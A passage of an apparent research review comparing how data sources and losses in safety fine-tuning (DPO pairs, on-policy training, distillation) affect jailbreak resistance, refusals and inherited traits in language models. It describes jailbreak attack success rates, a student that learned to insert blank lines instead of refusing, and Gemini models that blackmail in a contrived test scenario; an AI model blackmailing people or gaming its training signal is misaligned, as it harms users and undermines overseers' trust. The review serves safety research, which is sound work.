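With the new loss, stored responses matched fresh ones on reasoning and did slightly better on safety, in less than a tenth of the time. This suggests that much of OPSA's reasoning advantage may come from its loss. The result also agrees with Piskorz and colleagues' finding that the source of the text mattered little when the distillation loss stayed the same. But Lee and colleagues tested only one very small model, and they kept ordinary SFT for the harmful prompts. The experiment is therefore better evidence about preserving reasoning than about learning to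 refuse.

The same uncertainty affects *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026). As in Irpan and colleagues' experiment, the model learns to treat a jailbreak like the plain request. Here, though, it writes a new response to the jailbreak at every training step, and a frozen copy that sees only the plain request scores each token. Han and colleagues compared this method with SFT on answers that the frozen copy had written in advance, so the two methods differed in both the age of the data and the loss.

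On a fixed set of new jailbreaks, the two methods were about equally safe. Three models started with an ASR of 32% to 38% and ended at 0% to 1% with the on-policy method and 0% to 4% with SFT. As a harder test, Han and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each model. These attackers succeeded on at most about 1% of harmful requests against the on-policy models. For the SFT models, the results section gives an average of 5%, but the abstract implies 13% and the introduction gives 87%. All three figures favor the on-policy method, but the size of its advantage is unclear.

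Fresh data also reduced sycophancy. The three models adopted a user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after SFT and 8.1% after on-policy training.

The differences in other abilities were larger, at least for one model. Jailbreak training with SFT left gpt-oss-20b with less than 10% accuracy on tests of science, instruction following and math, while the version trained on-policy kept much more of its ability. After sycophancy training, the same model lost 15 to 35 points on these tests with SFT and at most about 7 with the on-policy method. In many of the other comparisons, the two methods had similar results.

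Another experiment shows how much the loss matters when all the responses are fresh. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) creates a teacher by adding a refusal direction to a model's activations, which makes it refuse even harmless requests. It compares the teacher's probabilities with the original model's to find the 50 tokens that the direction favors most often. The student then responds to 100 harmful prompts, and training pulls its probabilities toward the teacher's for those 50 tokens only. The next table shows the average ASR on seven tests and the average score on five tests of general ability.

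| Model | ASR before → after | General ability before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87% → 0.91% | 71.68 → 71.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59% → 1.48% | 68.90 → 69.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26% → 4.06% | 63.61 → 62.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.75% → 3.54% | 63.64 → 63.18 |

Both Qwen models became about three times safer with almost no drop in capability, though none of these tests directly measures over-refusal. When Li and colleagues applied the loss to the whole vocabulary instead of the 50 tokens, Llama-3.2-3B's average score on math and code fell from about 45.6 before training to 41.1, compared with 44.9 for the full method. The student wrote fresh responses in both versions, so fresh data alone did not remove the safety tax.

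Training on the student's fresh responses did not guarantee safety either. For Llama-3-8B, the researchers also tried choosing the 50 tokens from the original model's responses instead of the teacher's. Most of the chosen tokens were line breaks and other formatting. Training on fresh responses then raised the student's ASR on JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, from 1% to 75%, because the student had learned to insert blank lines instead of refusing.

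## Preference pairs from the model itself and from others

Most of the safety training described so far gives the model one response to learn from at a time. Preference training uses two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. The model being trained may have written both responses, one of them, or neither, with the rest coming from other models or people. Training on pairs written entirely by the model itself produced the safest models in one set of experiments but removed more than half of a model's refusals in another.

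### Direct preference optimization

Both sets of experiments used direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023. It starts from the same objective as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$. Rearranging the earlier formula for the best policy $\pi^*$ gives the reward as

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

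Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this training, and $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. A policy therefore implies a reward for every response, based on how much more likely the response has become since training began.

The usual model of preferences says that people choose response $y^+$ over $y^-$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. In the difference between the two rewards, $Z(x)$ cancels. DPO trains the policy $\pi$ to predict the recorded labels by minimizing the average over all pairs of

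$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

Each DPO update needs only the probabilities that the model being trained and the reference model give to two recorded responses. The model doesn't have to write anything during training, and no reward model has to score new text, so DPO can run on a fixed dataset.

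At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the difference is zero and the loss is $\ln 2\approx0.69$. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, a common setting, and training raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 5. The gap is 10, the term in brackets is 1, and the loss falls to about 0.31. Because the loss depends only on the gap, it would be the same if the log-probability of the preferred response had fallen by 20 and that of the rejected one by 30, so DPO can reduce the loss even when both responses become less likely.

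*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) points out two weaknesses of this loss for safety training. The loss does not explicitly penalize responses outside the pair, which may include harmful ones. The push from each pair also fades as the gap grows, because it is proportional to one minus the predicted probability of the label. This factor is 0.5 at the start, 0.27 at a gap of 10 and less than 0.01 at a gap of 50.

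Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* that DPO can reach the best policy for the original objective only with infinitely many preference pairs. Real datasets are finite, so the choice of pairs can affect which policy DPO produces.

DPO researchers use the term "on-policy" loosely. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) applies it to pairs from the current model or a recent checkpoint, including a batch that the model writes before training begins. The two main safety experiments used batches written before training, so they compare a model's own stored responses with responses from other sources and do not test pairs that are regenerated throughout training.

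### Seven ways of building the pairs

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, compared seven sources of preference pairs on six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each. They first fine-tuned each model on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples. Then they ran DPO on 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF, a dataset of harmful and sensitive requests, changing only how they built the pairs.

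In the safety test, each model received 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5, and only a score of 5 counted as a successful attack. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, for Llama-2-7B and the average for all six models.

| Preferred response | Rejected response | Llama-2-7B | Six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own best | The model's own worst | 10 | 14.3 |
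| SafeRLHF response that people chose | SafeRLHF response that people rejected | 22 | 25.7 |
| Best from a pool of 11 models | Worst from the same pool | 25 | 22.2 |
| Best from a pool of the six models | Worst from the same pool | 39 | 28.3 |
| A larger model's | The model's own | 47 | 54.8 |
| SafeRLHF response that people chose | The model's own | 51 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o's | The model's own | 53 | 53.8 |

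A reward model picked the best and worst responses in the first, third and fourth rows. All six models had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) when trained on pairs of their own responses. Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn safety best from their own outputs.

But the table shows a larger difference between pairs whose two answers come from the same source and pairs that combine an outside answer with one of the model's own. In each of the six models, all three kinds of mismatched pair led to a higher ASR than any of the four matched kinds. The human-labeled SafeRLHF pairs also come from outside, since other models wrote both responses and people chose between them. Yet they led to a much lower average ASR than GPT-4o's answers did, 25.7% against 53.8%.

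The two rows with human-chosen responses are the most informative because their preferred responses come from the same dataset and only the rejected responses differ. Replacing borrowed rejected responses with the model's own raised the average ASR from 25.7% to 56.5%. If borrowing itself were the problem, this change should have lowered the ASR.

Borrowing may still have some effect, since the matched borrowed pairs ended 8 to 14 points above the model's own pairs on average. This gap is harder to interpret because the "borrowed" SafeRLHF text was already somewhat familiar to the model, whose earlier fine-tuning took its safety examples from the same dataset.

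The labels also differed. In the three mismatched rows, the source alone decided the label, and nobody checked which response was safer. If the model had refused a request and the outside response discussed it at length, the pair would have trained the model away from refusing. Wang and colleagues describe a version in which a reward model labels the mixed pairs, but their safety results don't include it. Bad labels could explain part of the damage.

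With 100 test requests, small differences may be due to chance. For Llama-2-7B, the 31-point gap between GPT-4o's answers and the human-labeled pairs is nearly five standard errors, but the 12-point gap between the human-labeled pairs and the model's own is a little over two. All six models were tested on the same 100 requests, so agreement between them doesn't show that the result holds for other kinds of harm. Wang and colleagues also found a similar pattern after training on 10,000 prompts from HH-RLHF, another preference dataset.

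The ranking also depends on how attack success is measured. A simpler test counts an attack as successful if the answer contains none of a list of stock refusal phrases. By that test, pairs from the pool of 11 models did best, with an average attack success rate of 36%, compared with 54% for the model's own pairs. Mismatched pairs still did worst on average, at 77% to 86%. The phrase test misses refusals in unusual wording, so GPT-4o's judgment is probably the better guide. But the disagreement between the two measures is another reason not to treat self-written pairs as clearly safer than every matched alternative.

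Wang and colleagues report no ASR from before DPO, so the results cannot be counted as erosion. Nor did the tests cover over-refusal.

### What a model learns from mismatched pairs

The training loss suggests why mismatched pairs did badly. It dropped almost to zero within the first few steps when GPT-4o's answers were the preferred responses, but fell slowly and stayed fairly high with the model's own pairs. At a loss of 0.01, a typical pair changes the model only about 2% as strongly as it did at the start. Models trained on the mismatched pairs therefore met the training objective almost at once and had little left to learn from them, yet in some model families they still answered most harmful requests.

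Wang and colleagues argue that the model had learned to recognize GPT-4o's style. If GPT-4o wrote every preferred response and the model wrote every rejected one, any consistent difference in their writing predicts which response is preferred. The model can then lower the loss by writing more like GPT-4o, whether or not it refuses.

The researchers trained a linear classifier to measure how easily preferred responses could be separated from rejected ones. On the GPT-4o pairs, it gave nearly every preferred response a score close to 1 and nearly every rejected one a score close to 0. On the model's own pairs, the two groups' scores overlapped. Across all the models and kinds of pair, ASR was lowest at moderate separability. A model may learn style from pairs that are very easy to separate, while pairs that are very hard to separate may contain too little information about safety, or even contradictory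 labels.

This pattern is a correlation. The kinds of pair differ in who wrote the answers, how they were labeled and how good they are, and any of these differences could affect both separability and safety. Wang and colleagues therefore tried to remove particular shortcuts from the pairs that compare human-chosen answers with the model's own.

| Change to the pairs | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
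| Similar average length for preferred and rejected responses | 49% |
| No formatting leftovers, such as speaker labels and list symbols | 60% |
| Equal scores for relevance to the prompt | 53% |

None of the changes clearly helped. The standard error of a difference between two of these figures is about 7 points, so even the rise to 60% could be chance. The model may have used some other feature of the text, or several weak ones together. The two texts in a pair could also differ greatly in length even though the average lengths are similar. The style explanation fits the loss and the classifier results, but nobody has yet identified the feature that the models learned.

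*Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) later found a related problem without changing who wrote the responses. It used mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence, to estimate how well a model "comprehends" each half of a preference pair. Larger gaps in comprehension between the halves were associated with worse safety. Adjusting the strength of training on each half to account for the gap improved the safety of Qwen-2-7B-Instruct by 8.01% on StrongREJECT.

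### Refusals lost to the model's own pairs

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Unintentional Unalignment* that training on a model's own preference pairs can weaken safety even if the model already refuses unsafe prompts, so these pairs are not always the safer choice. They started from two published chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT, and about 370 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt. A judge model classified the responses as refusals or non-refusals, and refusals were always preferred to non-refusals. If both responses were of the same type, a reward model chose between them.

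DPO on these pairs lowered Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. This is erosion in the full sense, and it is surprising because the training was meant only to make the models refuse more, and no part of it rewarded helpfulness.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so those pairs contained no example of what to avoid. When asked to advertise a pyramid scheme, for instance, Llama declined twice in nearly the same words. After DPO trained it to prefer one of these refusals to the other, it wrote the advertisement.

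### How preferring No to Never can produce Yes

Razin and colleagues call the cause likelihood displacement. The gap in probability between the two responses grows, as the loss requires, but the preferred response becomes less likely. Since all probabilities sum to 1, other responses must become more likely. The displacement is benign if those responses are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they mean the opposite.

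A small example shows how this can happen. A language model's internal state is a list of numbers, and each token has its own list. To score a token, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. It then converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose each list has two entries, the vocabulary has three tokens, and the state starts at (1, 1).

| Token | Its numbers | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
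|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 1) | 3 | 72% | 3 | 50% |
| Never | (3, −1) | 2 | 27% | −3 | 0.1% |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | −1 | 1% | 3 | 50% |

Training the model to prefer No to Never moves the state in the direction of the difference between their numbers, (2, 1) − (3, −1) = (−1, 2). One full step takes it to (0, 3). No is now far more likely than Never, as intended, but the probability of No has fallen by 22 points and the probability of Yes has risen by 49.

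The first number represents disagreement. It is higher for "Never" than for "No", so moving away from "Never" also moves the state away from disagreement. If the rejected token were "Yes", the difference would be (4, 0), and a quarter of a step would take the state to (2, 1). The probability of "No" would again fall to 50%, but the other 50% would go to "Never", which would do no harm.

Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They gave a model a statement, asked whether it agreed, and trained it on that single prompt to prefer one single-word answer over another. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer No to Never, the probability of No fell by as much as 84 percentage points during training. In all eight stable runs, Yes was among the three tokens that had gained the most probability after five steps, with an average gain of 40 points. By step 25, the tokens with the largest gains were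 other forms of "no", such as the lowercase word. The reversal was therefore temporary in this model, and whether it causes harm may depend on how long training lasts.

For longer responses, the relevant quantity is how similar the internal states are while the model processes each one. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the states over all tokens of the preferred response and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

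$$\text{CHES}=\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\lVert H^+\rVert^2,$$

where the first term multiplies the two sums entry by entry and adds up the results, and the second does the same for $H^+$ with itself. If $H^+$ is (3, 0), a similar rejected response with $H^-$ = (3, 1) gives a score of 9 − 9 = 0. A dissimilar one with $H^-$ = (−1, 2) gives −3 − 9 = −12. The theory predicts more displacement at higher scores.

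To check this, the researchers trained models on groups of 512 ordinary preference pairs, with scores that differed between groups. The probability of the preferred responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in those with the lowest scores. Two other measures of similarity did not predict displacement. One was based on the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, and the second on the last internal state alone.

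### Keeping the least similar pairs

Filtering pairs by this score can also prevent the drop in refusals. Razin and colleagues ranked their own-response pairs by a length-adjusted version of the score, because longer rejected responses tend to raise the unadjusted one, and kept only the lowest-scoring 5%. Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score high, so the filter tended to keep pairs with one of each. DPO on the remaining pairs raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but keeping more lowered refusal rates again.

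They also tried a loss with an added SFT term for the preferred response. This kept refusals from falling too, but it increased them less than filtering did.

Finally, they trained both models on preference pairs from other models. For each prompt, they randomly drew a refusal and a non-refusal from SORRY-Bench, which contains human-labeled responses from a diverse set of models. These pairs caused neither displacement nor a loss of refusals. So for a model that already refuses, pairs from other models with a clear contrast were safer than its own unfiltered pairs.

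The filtered and borrowed runs differed from the damaging one in more than similarity. The filtered run used 5% of 370 pairs, or about 18. At the stated batch size of 32, that is one update, compared with about a dozen for the full set. A shorter run could do less damage regardless of which pairs it used, although that alone would not explain why refusals increased. A run on a random 5% of the pairs would be a fairer comparison. The run on borrowed pairs used a learning rate five times lower, because Razin and colleagues chose the highest rate that gave stable training on each dataset.

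Filtering didn't eliminate displacement either. The average log-probability of Llama's preferred responses fell by 48.1 with all the pairs and by 27.7 with the filtered ones. Refusals rose anyway, so the lost probability must have gone largely to other refusals. Safety depends on where the probability goes, which a fall in the preferred response's probability doesn't show.

Later work supports this distinction. *Suan* (2026) found that the likelihood of preferred responses fell markedly when Gemma-2 was trained with DPO or with SafeDPO, a safety variant. Yet across several models, both methods were among the best on harmlessness, though they increased over-refusal and lowered output quality. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found that adding an SFT term to DPO largely suppressed the fall in the likelihood of preferred responses.

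### Fitting the two results together

The studies disagree about whether a model's own pairs are safe to train on, but their results are consistent if what matters is how the two responses in a pair differ. When GPT-4o writes all the preferred responses and the model writes all the rejected ones, style predicts the label, so the model can learn style instead of safety. When both responses are refusals, the pair teaches almost nothing about safety, and widening the gap between their probabilities can make compliance more likely. A useful pair has one safe response and one unsafe response that are otherwise similar.

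A diverse set of models wrote the borrowed pairs in Razin and colleagues' experiment, so the two responses in a pair often differed in style as well as content. But any of the models could have written either response, so style was a less reliable guide to the label than in the GPT-4o pairs. Differences in style may therefore be harmless as long as they don't consistently favor one side. Wang and colleagues' results with pools of several models are consistent with this, since a given model could supply either response and the results were much better than with a fixed outside model.

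How often a model refuses before training helps to explain why its own pairs had such different effects. Suppose a model refuses a certain request half the time. Four responses will include both a refusal and an answer 87.5% of the time, and a reward model can then pick one of each. If another model refuses 90% of the time and writes only two responses, they will include both only 18% of the time. Wang and colleagues' models were closer to the first case and Razin and colleagues' to the second.

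| | Wang and colleagues | Razin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Base models after brief fine-tuning, half of it on safety data | Published chat models with 74% to 81% refusals |
| The model's own pairs | Best and worst of several responses | Two responses |
| Labels | Reward model | Refusal judge, with a reward model for ties |
| Training | 10,000 pairs, three epochs | About 370 pairs, one epoch |
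| Learning rate | $5\times10^{-7}$ | $5\times10^{-6}$ |
| Measure | Severely harmful answers to 100 requests | Refusals on the training prompts and held-out prompts |

The measures also differ, and a fall in refusals does not necessarily raise the ASR. The tenfold difference in learning rate matters too, since training on a few hundred pairs at the higher rate could damage a model that the lower rate would leave intact.

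This reconciliation is still a hypothesis. Wang and colleagues did not calculate similarity scores for their pairs, and Razin and colleagues did not train a classifier on theirs, so we cannot use a common scale to check that one set of pairs is too different and the other too similar. The two measures also may not be opposites, because a classifier detects differences that recur across the whole dataset, while the similarity score compares the two responses in a single pair. If a dataset contained pairs of nearly identical refusals that always differed in one small habit of style, it would have both problems.

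A direct test would start with a chat model that refuses most harmful requests but not all. For each prompt, a developer would collect a refusal and a harmful answer from both that model and a second one. This gives four kinds of pair with equally clear labels: both responses from the first model, both from the second, and the two mixtures. If mismatch is the cause, the mixtures should do worst and the two matched kinds should do about equally well. If borrowing is the cause, pairs written entirely by the second model should do worst. A limited search found no such experiment.

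### When a model's own pairs improve helpfulness

Researchers have studied what makes preference data useful more thoroughly for helpfulness than for safety. Sun and colleagues trained three models with DPO in two rounds. Each round used either static pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses by many models, or pairs the model wrote at the start of the round. Both kinds of pairs had the same prompts, and the same reward model labeled them. The researchers measured how often a judge preferred the model's answers to reference answers on AlpacaEval 2, correcting for length. The table shows the change in this win rate in percentage points.

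| Starting point | Static pairs | Own pairs | Boundary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +3.1 | +9.5 | 0.62 |
| Llama after static pairs | +0.1 | +12.8 | 0.66 |
| Llama after own pairs | +2.3 | +10.5 | 0.69 |
| Zephyr-7B | +12.7 | +5.6 | 0.40 |
| Zephyr after static pairs | +3.0 | +12.5 | 0.66 |
| Zephyr after own pairs | +8.5 | +5.5 | 0.58 |
| Phi-2 | +0.2 | −1.6 | 0.23 |
| Phi-2 after static pairs | +0.5 | −1.1 | 0.25 |
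| Phi-2 after own pairs | +1.5 | +1.3 | 0.23 |

In the first round, Llama gained three times as much from its own pairs as from static ones, but Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own pairs as from static ones. Zephyr did best when it trained on static pairs first and its own pairs second, reaching a win rate of 33.3%, compared with 19.2% when it trained on its own pairs in both rounds.

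Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. A model that rarely writes good answers cannot learn much by comparing its own attempts, so it first needs diverse examples from elsewhere. Once it can write good answers, it has little left to learn from static pairs, and the quality of the responses matters more.

The boundary score is meant to show which stage a model has reached. It is the share of comparisons in which the reward model rates the model's response above the static one. (The paper's formula reverses the two counts, but its algorithm and results fit this reading.) If the score is above 0.5, the model's own pairs should work better. The score's prediction was correct in eight of the nine rows. The exception was Zephyr after training on its own pairs, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the low quality of those pairs.

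A further experiment tested whether the origin of the pairs matters apart from their diversity and quality. Zephyr was trained on pairs written by Llama, which were less diverse than the static pairs but of higher quality. In the first round, Llama's pairs raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, about as much as Zephyr's own pairs did. After a round of static pairs, they raised it by 8.6 points, much more than another round of static pairs did but less than the 12.5 points from Zephyr's own. Diversity and quality therefore account for much of the difference between static pairs and the model's own, but origin may still have contributed in the second round.

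The stages do not fully apply to safety. Llama-3-8B-Instruct improved most from its own pairs in this experiment, yet it lost more than half its refusals when it trained on its own pairs in Razin and colleagues' experiment. Two of its answers to an ordinary prompt probably differ enough in quality for a comparison to be useful, but two of its answers to a harmful prompt are usually both refusals. A model with a high boundary score writes good responses, but they may not differ in a way worth learning.

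Borrowed pairs can also be less useful even when both halves of each pair come from the same model. *CroCo* (2026) trained the multilingual model EuroLLM-9B on pairs written entirely by another model, aya-3B. The gains were at most 1.7 points and often absent, while EuroLLM's own pairs led to improvements in 10 of 14 settings. The paper attributes this difference to the origin of the data, though the difference was in multilingual tasks, not safety. The borrowed pairs did not cause catastrophic forgetting.

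### Human refusals, own refusals and models that never refuse

The closest thing to a later safety test of mismatched pairs comes from the video company Bilibili. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a chat model with 1.9 billion parameters to prefer refusals to unsafe requests, and compared refusals written by people with refusals the model wrote itself when instructed to refuse in its system prompt. In both cases, the rejected response was the model's ordinary answer.

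Training on the human refusals made the model refuse too often and caused catastrophic forgetting, while training on its own refusals had neither effect. Li and colleagues attribute this to the human refusals being text the model was very unlikely to produce. The report gives no figures for the size of the difference. The refusals also differed in content. In the published example, the human refusal is a stock apology that would fit any question, while the model's own refusal explains why computer viruses are harmful and suggests ways to guard against them. A model trained on stock apologies may well learn to give them in response to any question.

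This supports the idea that mismatch within a pair is harmful, although Wang and colleagues' models answered too many harmful requests, while Bilibili's refused too many requests overall. A model that learns a shortcut may err in either direction, depending on what the preferred responses have in common.

Matched pairs may not teach a model to refuse if it never refuses to begin with. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three failed attempts to teach refusals to a small Brazilian-Portuguese model with DPO. Two used borrowed pairs, and the third used a refusal and a harmful answer that the model itself had written. In that last attempt, the model learned to rank nearly every training pair correctly, but it refused none of 16 new harmful requests.

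The training figures suggest why. The implied reward of the preferred refusals rose by 0.85, which at $\beta=0.1$ means that their log-probability rose by 8.5, making them about 4,900 times as likely. But a refusal that started with a probability of one in a billion would still have a probability of only about one in 200,000, so the model would go on complying. Menezes and colleagues conclude that success on the training pairs is weak evidence of what a model will write on its own.

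They then used SFT on refusals, mixed with harmless requests and general data. This raised the second model version's refusal rate from between 1% and 3% to 97.2% on 218 new harmful requests. The failed DPO runs therefore did not erode any safety behavior, because the model had not yet learned to refuse. The source of the preference pairs made no visible difference.

Some developers now build pairs that would avoid several of these problems. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes pairs for a family of Japanese language models. Each model writes several responses to a safety prompt, and a judge scores them from 1 to 5. The best and worst responses form a pair only if the best scores above 3 and at least one point higher than the worst, and neither is more than one and a half times as long as the other. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) also takes both responses from the model's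 own output, on the grounds that refusals unnatural for the model encourage shortcuts.

Requiring a minimum score difference should exclude many pairs of near-identical refusals, and taking both responses from the same model removes the most obvious differences in style. But two refusals can still score one point apart if one is slightly more helpful. Requiring each pair to contain one safe and one unsafe response would be stricter, but a model that already refuses reliably would produce few such pairs, because it seldom writes an unsafe response.

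## Traits passed from teacher to student in Gemini's fine-tuning

Researchers at Google DeepMind found that deleting another model's bad responses and training on the rest often works poorly for Google's Gemini language models. Gemini could still pick up a fault from the remaining responses after the researchers removed the examples of it.

Google DeepMind was studying SFT because of an earlier result, reported in *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (June 2026). It gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only Gemini's usual SFT, then compared them with the production models, which had also gone through later stages such as RL. The tests included dilemmas with a wrong choice, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and a coding task in which the model could cheat. Google DeepMind also checked responses to 50,000 anonymized user prompts for unwanted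 behavior. The SFT-only models scored much like the production models throughout, so RL apparently did little to improve or worsen the behavior the models already had after SFT.

The researchers warn against extending this to other model families or to future versions of Gemini. One reader suggested that Gemini's safety RL may simply be weak, in which case the result is weak evidence about RL in general. The tests may also miss the properties that RL changes. Another reader asked how the models score after pretraining alone, since without that baseline the comparison can't separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining. The follow-up partly addresses this objection by keeping the pretrained model fixed and changing the SFT responses.

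### One student and several teachers

In the follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), Google DeepMind studied three traits that Gemini 3 Flash shows after its usual SFT:

- Blackmail: in a contrived scenario, the model finds evidence of an affair in a company's emails and can use it as leverage. The score is the share of runs in which it does.
- Date doubt: the model summarizes documents dated 2026, and the score is the share of responses that express doubt that it really is 2026. There were 800 such prompts.
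- Negative emotion: a user repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong, and a judge model rates the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10.

The researchers took 10,000 random prompts from the SFT data of Olmo 3, an open model that shows none of these traits to the same degree. They trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on these prompts with four different sets of responses. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had written the first set, which was Olmo's original data. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the other three sets. Other models wrote all four sets, so differences between the runs must come from what the responses contained.

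The student still blackmailed and doubted the date when Gemini 3.1 Pro was its teacher, but not when it learned from Olmo's data. With Kimi and GLM as teachers, the students' scores also moved toward their teachers', though the students doubted the date less than their teachers did and blackmailed more. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the researchers switched from Gemini's usual prompts to Olmo's, and the choice of teacher made no significant difference once they had switched.

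Blackmail also requires a model to notice the opportunity, which Olmo almost never did, so its lack of blackmail may only reflect limited ability. That explanation works less well for Gemini 3 Flash trained on Olmo's data. It noticed the opportunity slightly less often than the other versions but was also the least likely to blackmail once it noticed.

The date result calls for caution because the trait is hard to reproduce. A reader of Google DeepMind's post found in a quick test that Google's open Gemma models expressed doubt about the date only a little more than a Qwen model did. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) found no date doubt in 64 responses from Gemini 3 Flash itself, though his test was smaller and may have been too weak to detect a low rate.

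### Replacing responses and deleting them

The researchers combined responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Olmo's data to find out which examples carried the traits. A judge model picked out the 540 prompts where either response involved role-play and the 734 where either mentioned a date. The researchers tested the effect of the role-play group on blackmail and of the date group on date doubt. The table shows the four kinds of run for each trait.

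| Responses to the selected prompts | Responses to all other prompts | Trait after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Absent |
| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini's | Present |
| None (prompts deleted) | Olmo's | Absent |

Replacing Gemini's responses on 5% to 7% of the prompts removed the trait, while deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. A filter that deleted examples involving role-play or dates would therefore have failed to remove the trait, even though it would have selected the right examples.

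A possible reason is that deletion leaves the student with no example of what to do instead. Suppose the student begins with even odds between two kinds of assistant, one that doubts the date and one that doesn't, and treats each training example as a clue to which it should be. Deleting the 734 date prompts leaves 9,266 Gemini responses. If each favors the doubting assistant by a factor of only 1.001, they raise the odds to about 10,500 to 1. If the date prompts are then restored with Olmo's responses, and each of those favors the other assistant by a factor of 1.02, the odds become about 195 to 1 against doubt. The factors are invented, but they show how a large number of weak clues can sustain the doubt after the deletion and still be outweighed by a few hundred clear examples.

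In random mixtures, date doubt rose roughly in proportion to Gemini's share of the responses. A smaller share was enough to increase blackmail, though the blackmail scores were noisier. The role-play result is also less specific than it looks, because almost every subset of prompts the researchers tried affected blackmail. One subset contained 89 prompts from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, that Gemini or Olmo had refused. Using Gemini's responses for only these prompts, less than 1% of the data, increased blackmail. For date doubt, only the date prompts had a larger effect than their number would predict.

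### Seven explanations

Google DeepMind began with seven hypotheses about why filtering fails. The results for blackmail and date doubt bear on them as follows.

| Hypothesis | What would happen | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Simple generalization | Mild examples of the trait escape the filter and lead to stronger forms | Still plausible |
| Subliminal learning | Unrelated text from the teacher carries the trait | Weakened |
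| Persona from pretraining | The student learns that it is Gemini and adopts what it read about Gemini | Weakened in its simplest form |
| Persona from SFT | The student infers what kind of assistant would write such responses | Still plausible |
| Underspecification | SFT doesn't cover the situation, so the student falls back on pretraining | Weakened |
| Bad prompts | Some prompts cause the trait whoever answers them | Weakened |
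| Locked in by pretraining | Any SFT data would produce the trait | Contradicted |

Every run used the same prompts and pretrained model, and only the responses differed, so the contrast between teachers counts against the last three explanations. Under the simplest persona hypothesis, Gemini's traits should appear and disappear together, but negative emotion behaved differently from the other two. Negative emotion could still come from underspecification, bad prompts, or responses to frustrating prompts that occur only in Gemini's own data.

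The two plausible explanations are hard to tell apart because the same text can be read as faintly resembling blackmail or as merely sounding like an assistant who would blackmail. According to the researchers, the results of mixing the data at random mildly support the persona explanation but don't settle which is right.

### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning would be the most troubling explanation, because no inspection of the text could reveal the problem. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described giving a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and having it generate unrelated text, such as lists of numbers. They removed any reference to the trait and trained a student model on the lists, and the student came to prefer owls too. They also reported the effect for misaligned behavior, and when the training text was code or written reasoning.

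Their theory rests on a shared starting point. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights that both models start from, and let the teacher acquire its trait through a small change $\delta$. For an unrelated input, let $J$ contain the rates at which the model's outputs change with its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. One small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J\delta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

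$$\delta^\top(\eta J^\top J\delta)=\eta\lVert J\delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

Whatever the input, the student therefore moves toward the teacher's change whenever the two models' outputs differ, and never away from it. Suppose a model has two weights, and the teacher's change raised only the first, by 0.1. If the output on some input rises by 1 per unit of the first weight and 2 per unit of the second, the teacher's output is 0.1 higher than the student's. Imitating it raises both of the student's weights, including the first, which carries the trait.

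If the student and teacher start from different weights, most of the difference between their outputs comes from that, and the step that reduces it need not overlap with $\delta$. The argument also covers only one small step, while real training involves many.

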